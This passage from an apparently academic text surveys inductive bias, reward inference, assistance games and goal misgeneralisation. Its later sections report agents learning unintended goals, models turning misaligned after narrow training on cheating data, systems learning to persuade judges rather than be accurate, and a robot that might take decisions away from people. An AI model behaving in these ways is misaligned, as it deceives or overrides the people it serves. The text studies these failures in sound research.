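| 4 | The same, plus a surcharge on the first trip only | 25.85 | 2.85 |

With two parameters there is exactly one solution, and its rate is a steep 3 euros per kilometre because the rate has to account for the rounding. With three, the surcharge accounts for about 4 cents of the difference between the fares, so the rate can be lower. Like the spikes, the surcharges help to fit the recorded trips but have no effect on a new one. Each larger model can reproduce the smaller model's solution by setting the new surcharge to zero, so adding parameters can never increase the smallest norm.

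Some researchers dispute that double descent contradicts the traditional picture. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that the second descent disappears for several other kinds of model if we count effective parameters instead of actual ones. Curth's team did not examine deep networks.

### What gradient descent chooses

We imposed the smallest norm as a rule, but gradient descent on a linear model can find the smallest-norm solution without that rule. Zhang and colleagues explain why. A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of a training input, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits every label, and it has the smallest norm of all the solutions that do.

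That combination, w, also has the smallest squared norm of any exact solution. Any other exact solution can be written as w + v, where v contributes nothing on any training input. This makes v perpendicular to all the training inputs, and therefore to w, which is a combination of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm of w + v is that of w plus that of v.

The only training input at the kiosk is one pencil and two pens, so gradient descent starting from zero moves along the line on which a pen costs twice as much as a pencil. It stops at 0.40 euros for a pencil and 0.80 for a pen, the same prices that Tikhonov's method approaches as its penalty shrinks. If it starts from last year's prices, it stops at 1.40 and 0.30, so the bias depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm.

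A small norm does not reliably mean good predictions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues calculated the smallest-norm solution for a linear model with a large set of fixed features and got a test error of 1.2%. Processing the images with a standard filter first halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

### The share of parameter space

Gradient descent may not be the main source of the bias in deep networks. Wilson describes a "guess and check" experiment by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network had a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. This procedure doesn't use gradients, so its bias must come from the architecture (how the units are arranged and connected) and the distribution of the random weights.

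Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that networks learn through training with those produced by random weights. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to every test item. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often random weights would produce the same function, given that the network fitted the training data. The tasks included classifying images and film reviews, always into two classes. Some functions were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others under random sampling, and the probable ones were also those that training usually found. Changing the optimiser or its settings made smaller but measurable differences. The estimates for random weights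 relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so the agreement is strong evidence only about wide networks.

One reason random weights favour some functions so strongly is that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, and a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is 0, the incoming weights don't matter, so all 3^10 = 59,049 settings of them give the same function. A function that needs the unit may allow only a few of those settings. Functions that need few units therefore take up more of the parameter space. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a result of this kind, which Ebtekar and colleagues summarise: functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up a disproportionately large region of a wide network's parameter space.

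In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of networks' bias towards simple functions to test whether that bias is what makes them generalise. Their networks learned yes-or-no functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs, so there are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. They measured a function's complexity by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed. In 100 million random draws of the weights, simple functions were exponentially more common than complex ones. Drawing the weights from a distribution eight times as wide weakened this bias, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

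They then trained both versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the network with the strong bias generalised well and the one with the weaker bias did much worse. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

A bias of 10^25 can still be too weak, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function's probability halves with each bit, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If it halves only every two bits, the functions at one level are together 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable as those 100 bits simpler. A learner with this weaker bias will therefore nearly always find a complex function that happens to fit the data.

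In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function more complex than a chosen limit. Once the limit was above the target's complexity, raising it further steadily increased the random learner's errors but had little effect on those of the network with the strong bias. This network did not need a restricted hypothesis class, because it rarely chose complex functions.

These functions are tiny compared with photographs, for which the table of Zhang and colleagues' results gives more direct evidence that architecture matters. The plain network and the small Inception network had similar numbers of weights and both fitted the training data perfectly, but the plain network's test accuracy was 52% and Inception's was 86%. Inception is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so what it learns about an ear in one corner also applies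 in another.

Networks also learn which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel. Wilson notes that a network trained to estimate the angle can represent them similarly in its later layers, whereas a polynomial uses fixed features. Wilson considers this kind of learning much more distinctive of neural networks than benign interpolation or double descent.

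### Compression bounds and unrelated tasks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, connect the simplicity of trained networks to a bound on their errors. If a code fixed in advance describes a trained network in K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

where n is the number of training examples. This resembles the PAC-Bayes bound for a single hypothesis, with more weight for hypotheses that have short descriptions.

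Storing 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits. With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. But if we can compress the network to 4,000 bits without spoiling its predictions, the square root is only 0.17. Trained networks are very compressible. Wilson reports that in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a refined bound of this type to guarantee, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

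The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that fits them all can hardly have a shorter description. The square root is then greater than 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

Goldblum and colleagues used such bounds to ask whether the bias of an image network suits other kinds of data. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels have no particular connection, so the design of a convolutional network should be a handicap. The networks still predicted well, and the compression bounds accounted for most of their performance.

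Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the effect was stronger in its larger versions. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, has the short formula (2 + i) × i, with i starting at 0. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, so the results for untrained models are more informative about architecture. The researchers drew random weights for GPT-2, an earlier model, and had each network generate a binary sequence of ten symbols. Repetitive sequences, such as the same symbol ten times, were exponentially more common than irregular ones.

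### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Wilson concludes from results like these that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation, only a very flexible hypothesis class with a preference bias, which Wilson calls a "soft inductive bias". For example, rotating a molecule does not change its properties, and engineers can build this symmetry into a network as a fixed constraint. In work that Wilson describes, a preference for the symmetry often worked as well as the constraint when the symmetry was exact, and much better when it was only approximate. On this view, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds explain why such learners generalise, and only theories that penalise the size of the whole hypothesis class have trouble explaining the results.

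Sterkenburg and colleagues think the newer explanations of generalisation leave out a step. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a class of functions and hold whether or not the world is simple. The newer explanations concern a property of the one function the learner selects, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking any such property to generalisation. In their view, calling the property "simplicity" makes "a substantive and unargued assumption" look like an application of Occam's razor.

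The taxi table illustrates their point. Suppose the company charges 3 euros per kilometre and gives a discount of 1 euro. The two recorded fares of 11 and 11.30 are then exact, and 10 kilometres cost 29 euros. The model with two parameters predicts this fare exactly, while the one with four is wrong by 3.15 euros. The data and the method are the same as before, but there is no second descent. Choosing the smallest norm helped before only because it happened to suit the true tariff.

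The compression bound seems to be a counterexample, since it applies to an individual network. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which depends on the problem. The bound is still a guarantee, but it does not explain why networks with such short descriptions can fit photographs of cats and ships, so the objection stands on that question.

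One possible answer is that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too strong to assume in general, and if the success of machine learning is the evidence for it, it cannot also explain that success. Another possible answer is that people make the data simple. For example, the people who made CIFAR-10 chose its ten classes and collected pictures to match. This explanation fits curated collections better than text gathered from the web.

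A third answer explains success in each domain separately, without a general principle. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. In the same year, Damien Teney and colleagues argued that the usual simplicity bias is close to ideal for classifying images but not for some other tasks, including learning from tables. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' results on tables, because a bias can be good enough to generalise without being the best one. The domain-by-domain approach seems the most promising because researchers can check the data for the claimed regularities, but it gives no reason to expect success in a new domain.

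### How close networks come to universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of the evidence for a simplicity bias but ask of Goldblum's argument, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" An appeal to past success conflicts with the result that past problems alone provide no information about the next one. They answer with the information vantage point, and cite several findings that networks may roughly approximate Solomonoff induction from one.

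One is Buzaglo's result about narrow networks, because a small network can directly encode a small circuit. Another is Arthur Jacot's 2026 result that, under certain assumptions, a particular norm of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network directly on the output of random programs, run with a time limit. The network had to predict the output of new programs from the part it had already seen, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff induction on such data.

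Ebtekar and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Narrow networks differ from short programs, and it is unclear whether practical training methods minimise Jacot's norm. The training data alone also cannot explain Grau-Moya's result, because the network must already have had a suitable bias.

Standard networks also cannot run some short programs. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol it produces. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this rules out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, but it is still not a universal computer if the length of its text is limited.

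### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a strong bias may leave many different solutions that pass every check in the training procedure, a situation called underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied it in 2020 by training groups of models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the initial weights. Models in a group had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data but behaved differently in stress tests, for example on distorted photographs. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics, and the prediction of patients' risks from health records.

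In the kiosk example, the program that started from zero estimated that a pencil costs 40 cents, while the one that started from last year's prices estimated 1.40 euros. If every customer buys two pens for each pencil, both programs predict every bill correctly, however many bills we test them on. Their predictions differ when somebody buys only a pencil. An agent's training can leave its goal open in the same way, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.

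The experiments on simplicity are also consistent with such differences. When Mingard and colleagues trained their networks on seven-bit functions from 1,000 random starts, the networks converged on many different functions that all fitted the training data. In large image networks, according to Wilson, simple curves through parameter space connect the solutions from different starts. The training loss stays close to zero along such a curve, but the predictions on test data change.

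A common test for language models and other sequence models is to make the problems longer. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Model Successor Functions*, compare this with how children learn to count. Children first learn the words for one to four separately, then grasp that adding an object always moves them to the next number. Chang and Bisk report that deep learning models had not made this generalisation in counting, and they cite similar failures with grammars and graphs. The rule for counting is very short, so a learner close to universal induction should find it quickly. Language models have improved greatly since then, but they may succeed on long problems because they saw longer examples in training rather than because they learned the rule.

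Chang and Bisk also observe that once models score almost perfectly on problems of familiar size, those scores no longer distinguish them. They propose a weighted sum of a model's error rates on increasingly hard levels, with weights that sum to 1. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a model that fails completely from the first new level scores 1, while one with error rates of 10%, 20% and 40% on the first three levels and complete failure after that scores 0.275. The measure makes sense only if each level follows from the previous one by a fixed rule, as with longer and longer counting problems. No such rule leads from solving mazes to writing poems.

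## Inferring a goal that nobody has written down

If nobody can say which photograph would be right for a grandmother, the pictures she has already hung on her wall may help. Many researchers treat such a goal as an unknown quantity and estimate it from what people do or choose. This is learning from examples, so it needs an inductive bias, which has to cover both the goals people are likely to have and how they act on them.

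### From behaviour to reward

The usual model of goal-directed behaviour is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

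r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In inverse reinforcement learning, the task is to observe someone's behaviour over time and determine "the reward function being optimized". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this definition, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000.

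A person's behaviour alone is never enough to identify the reward they are pursuing. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the person does. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Reward functions can also differ in less obvious ways and still lead to the same behaviour. Suppose someone walks from home through a park to a café and stops there. If the only reward is 10 for reaching the café, then with γ = 0.9 the walk has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose the rewards are instead 4.5 for entering the park, 5 for going on to the café and −5 for turning back home. The return of the walk is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, again 9, and the return of a trip to the park and back is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, as before. Both reward functions lead to the same behaviour, although only the second rewards reaching the park. In general, we can choose any number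 Φ(s) for each state (zero where the process ends) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 and called it potential shaping. In the example, Φ is 5 for the park and 0 elsewhere.

### Tea, coffee and habit

So far we have assumed that people choose well. Suppose a colleague always picks tea over coffee. The colleague may like tea and choose sensibly, dislike tea and pick the worse drink every time, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, however long we watch.

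Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalised this example. They call the rule that turns a reward function R into a policy a planner, p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Three such pairs exist for every policy:

- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else.
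- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner ignores the reward and always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.

The first pair looks reasonable for a single choice of drink, but when applied to a whole life, it implies that someone who misses a train wanted to miss it.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner maps the one to the other. Watching the person in more situations does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. They also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on how badly a machine can do when it does not know the reward function. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible under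 any policy and any reward function.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems for prediction, this result assumes nothing about which explanations are likely, so the natural remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes something. Given any compatible pair, a short extra instruction ("apply p to R") produces π, so K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R). Given π, another short instruction ("ignore the reward and do π") produces the habit explanation. Putting the two steps together,

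K(habit explanation) ≤ K(p, R) + a constant

for every compatible pair. The habit explanation is therefore about as short as the shortest explanation there is, and the same argument works for the other two pairs in the list. Moreover, any pair (p, R) has a reversed twin, in which the rewards have the opposite sign and the planner switches the sign back before using them. The twin needs only a few more symbols, so a preference for short programs cannot distinguish a sensible account of someone's wishes from one in which they want the exact opposite.

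The choice of programming language matters, as in Solomonoff induction, but nobody could design one that favours the right pair without already knowing which pair is right. Counting running time as well as length makes no real difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the three degenerate ones. They reason that a sensible pair must describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Each pair and its twin are almost equally complex, which is enough to show that we cannot identify the right one by its simplicity.

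### Supplying the missing assumptions

People do guess what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, which says that people usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If tea has reward t and coffee has reward c, then

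P(tea) = e^(βt) / (e^(βt) + e^(βc))

where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better drink. For a colleague who picks tea nine times out of ten, β(t − c) = ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, tea is worth 2.2 more than coffee, but with β = −1 coffee is worth 2.2 more than tea. No number of further choices would reveal the sign of β, so the learner has to assume that it is positive.

Assuming noisy rationality leads to wrong conclusions about people who repeatedly make the same mistake. If someone trying to lose weight buys biscuits every day, the formula assigns a high value to biscuits. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the preferences. Psychologists can test part of such a model, for example by asking people in the morning what they want to eat in the afternoon. But if people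 then eat something else, the experiment does not show whether their answer or their choice reflects what they want.

Examining the person's brain might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may be calling because she wants to win money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants Bob to win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has better cards. If we could read the procedure in her brain, we could tell which reason was hers, but only if we already knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence.

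### What each kind of data can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set this difficulty aside by assuming that the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. They then group together all the reward functions that would produce identical data, to find what the learner still couldn't determine.

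| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly rational person in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a noisily rational person in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
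| Error-free comparisons between such stretches | The scale of the rewards and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Suppose tea is worth 10, water 1 and coffee 0. An error-free judge of single drinks ranks them in that order, but would rank them the same way if water were worth 9. The difference matters if a machine must choose between fetching water and using a dispenser that is equally likely to produce tea or coffee, and so is worth 5 on average. A noisy judge with β = 0.2 would choose tea over water 86% of the time if water is worth 1, and 55% of the time if it is worth 9. However, the machine can infer water's value from these percentages only if the judge's mistakes follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues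 note that real data are unlikely to meet such assumptions perfectly.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same answer to the question being asked. A robot that only has to repeat the walk to the café does not need to know whether the park has a reward of its own. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people produced the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception, as the dispenser example shows.

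A goal inferred from choices in one environment may be too ambiguous to use in another. Suppose someone's choices reveal that pressing a dispenser's button is worth 5 on average. If the dispenser is equally likely to produce tea or coffee, tea could be worth 5 + x and coffee 5 − x, for any x. If a new dispenser produces tea 90% of the time, pressing its button is worth 5 + 0.8x, which could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad class of data, wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads. Observing people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Here, choices at both dispensers would give two equations, enough to find the values of tea and coffee.

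### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only watches a person act, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with this. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could wrongly learn to seek coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare beans are.

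"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a two-player game of the same name, also called an assistance game. The human and the robot both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ defines the human's goal. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values.

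In one of their examples, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple, with all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, the most valuable pair the human can make is two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to do what is best at the time then concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's, so teaching the robot produces more total value than making the most valuable pair.

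Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask the human about θ. Without any demonstration, it would make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever θ is. If it knew θ, its output would be worth about 67.8 on average, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 17.8. A robot certain from the start that θ = 0.5 would gain nothing by asking. Because the robot's reward depends on θ rather than on the human's approval, it gains nothing by making bad work look good.

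The prior limits what the robot can learn. In the example, every value of θ makes more office supplies better than fewer. If the human prefers an empty desk, the robot can never learn this from anything the human does, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. The game therefore needs a version of realisability for goals, meaning that the prior has to include the true goal or something close to it. A prior spread evenly over all conceivable goals would include it, but then one wish would be no evidence about any other. A useful prior also has to favour goals whose parts are related.

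The robot must also have a model of how people act on their goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster exact method that does not require the human to be perfectly rational. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that tries to maximise an irrational person's reward may do best by taking decisions away from that person.

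### An assistant in Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10^400. In its version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks with an assistant's help, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for every correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for every incorrect one.

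A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that does not yet know the goal usually places blocks wrongly. Even after tuning, its assistants built at most 7% of a house. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. In the same test with a simulated person, AssistanceZero's assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

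The choice of simulated person mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared them with several models. After five minutes, the real people had completed 42% of a house. A model that simply maximised reward had completed 97% and predicted human actions poorly. A model that imitated people's moves predicted them well but had completed only 17%. A model that combined imitation with planning had completed 44% and predicted people's moves almost as well as pure imitation did. This combination is a psychological assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for, and here the researchers could check it against data because they knew the goal.

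Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with the combined model and compared it with two others trained the way developers train language models. One learned to predict human actions, and the other went on to imitate an expert assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
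| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people also took part. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed one wrong block, it might remove several similar ones.

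The experiment shows that the approach can work with an enormous number of goals, but not that an assistant can cope with goals of an unfamiliar kind. The houses for training and testing came from the same collection, which gave the assistant a good prior. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the approach with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that usually follows imitation in training language models, because they found it hard to apply to this game.

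A more basic limit is that only the assistant didn't know the goal. The participants had a complete blueprint, whereas the composer of Reitman's fugue discovered the requirements while writing. In an assistance game, the goal θ is fixed from the start and the human knows it, so the game doesn't describe problems where nobody has yet worked out the goal.

### Can a reward express every goal?

All these methods look for a reward function. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, or also on the next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. Under each definition, they found tasks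 that no such reward can express.

Suppose, as in one of their examples, a commuter wants to take the bus one way and walk the other, in either order. Let the morning rewards be a for the bus and b for walking, and the evening rewards be c for the bus and d for walking. Without discounting, the two acceptable plans are worth a + d and b + c, and the two unacceptable ones are worth a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable plans cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones.

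The problem disappears if the evening state records how the commuter travelled in the morning, because the reward can then depend on the morning journey. So whether a reward can express a goal depends partly on how someone describes the situation. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward in a finite environment or establishing that none exists. But even if a suitable reward exists for a task in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

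In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward of this simple kind, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory.

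- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

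The commuter violates the last axiom, which allows a shared first step to shrink the difference between two evenings but not to reverse it. The commuter prefers walking home to taking the bus after a morning bus ride, but prefers the bus after a morning walk. If this is the only axiom that fails, a reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the entire history.

Goals with limits can violate independence. Suppose a courier firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the average risk of an accident at or below 1%. Plan A delivers 10 parcels with a risk of 1%, and plan B delivers 20 with a risk of 2%, so the firm must choose A. If a coin toss decides whether the van goes out, the firm can expect to deliver 10 parcels under plan B at an average risk of 1%, which is allowed, but only 5 under plan A, so it prefers B.

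Completeness seems the most doubtful axiom for ill-defined goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose parts can't be compared. An architect's client may have no view about whether a quiet bedroom is worth a darker kitchen, which is different from being indifferent. Using several rewards at once can express more goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, including the commuter's, some set of such rewards can characterise it, but this doesn't settle which trade-offs the client would accept.

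### Goal misgeneralisation

Even with the right reward function, training may produce an agent that pursues a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

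"Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the evidence fits several goals, and an inductive bias determines which one the system learns. In another test, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the training method.

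More varied training helps if it separates the candidate goals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere in a level when the training coins were spread over its rightmost 20%. But designers can only separate goals they have thought of. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines an alternative, which is to train agents to keep their worst regret across levels low instead of maximising their average reward. This gives more weight to rare levels in which two goals conflict. The agents that still failed were competent at reaching the wrong goal.

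The theory has advanced less far. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals can lead to goal misgeneralisation, but does not show how often this happens. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict how it will behave. It studies more than 100 ways of training agents and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

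Language models provide more varied evidence. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early case in which Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, evaluated arithmetic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. It asked a redundant question even when there were no unknowns. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model had to reach a goal in a small grid world. It succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door, but in other grids, useless objects that looked like goals systematically influenced its behaviour. The researchers conjecture that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, competed with the goal in the prompt, but the model may simply have been distracted.

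*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses how further training on narrow data, such as harmful advice or examples of cheating to get a high score, can make a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects. It groups this effect with goal misgeneralisation as a kind of unintended generalisation. The comparison is reasonable, because the narrow data do not determine how the model should behave elsewhere. But bad behaviour on many subjects is not yet evidence of one coherent goal, such as running to the right.

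The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is itself a poor substitute for the intended one. In one experiment on misspecification, feedback on answers made AI systems more likely to convince human judges that they were right, without making the answers more accurate. The distinction is clear in CoinRun because we know that the intended goal is the coin. It is harder to apply to a language model that learns from human judgements, because those judgements cover only some situations. If the model behaves unexpectedly in a situation they don't cover, we can call that misgeneralisation only if we can say what its goal there should have been.

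## Learning without a fixed loss or a single right answer

Methods for inferring a reward try to fill in the missing part of a problem before anyone solves it, but a learner can sometimes do without that part. Researchers have proved guarantees for learners that have not yet been given the loss, cannot identify the valid set of outputs, or are shown only one of many acceptable answers.

### Predicting before anyone chooses the loss

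Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3. A forecaster whose penalty is the squared error should report 0.3. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best report is 0, because the average penalty for reporting t is 0.3(1 − t) + 0.7t = 0.3 + 0.4t. A market trader who loses four times as much by leaving the awning down in rain as by putting it up on a dry day should put it up whenever the chance of rain p satisfies 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2, and so should put it up tomorrow.

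All three can work from the same number. If ℓ(y, t) is the loss from action t when the outcome is y (1 for rain, 0 for none), the best action is the t that minimises

p ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p) ℓ(0, t)

This adjustment needs no weather data, but it is only sure to be the best if p is the true chance of rain, which nobody can learn in general. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, therefore asked for something weaker. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a hypothesis class C if, for every loss ℓ in the family, there is an adjustment k such that

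expected loss of k(f(x)) ≤ lowest expected loss of any hypothesis in C + δ

Here δ is a small tolerance. The learner receives the data once, before anyone picks the loss, and must later do nearly as well on that loss as the best hypothesis for it.

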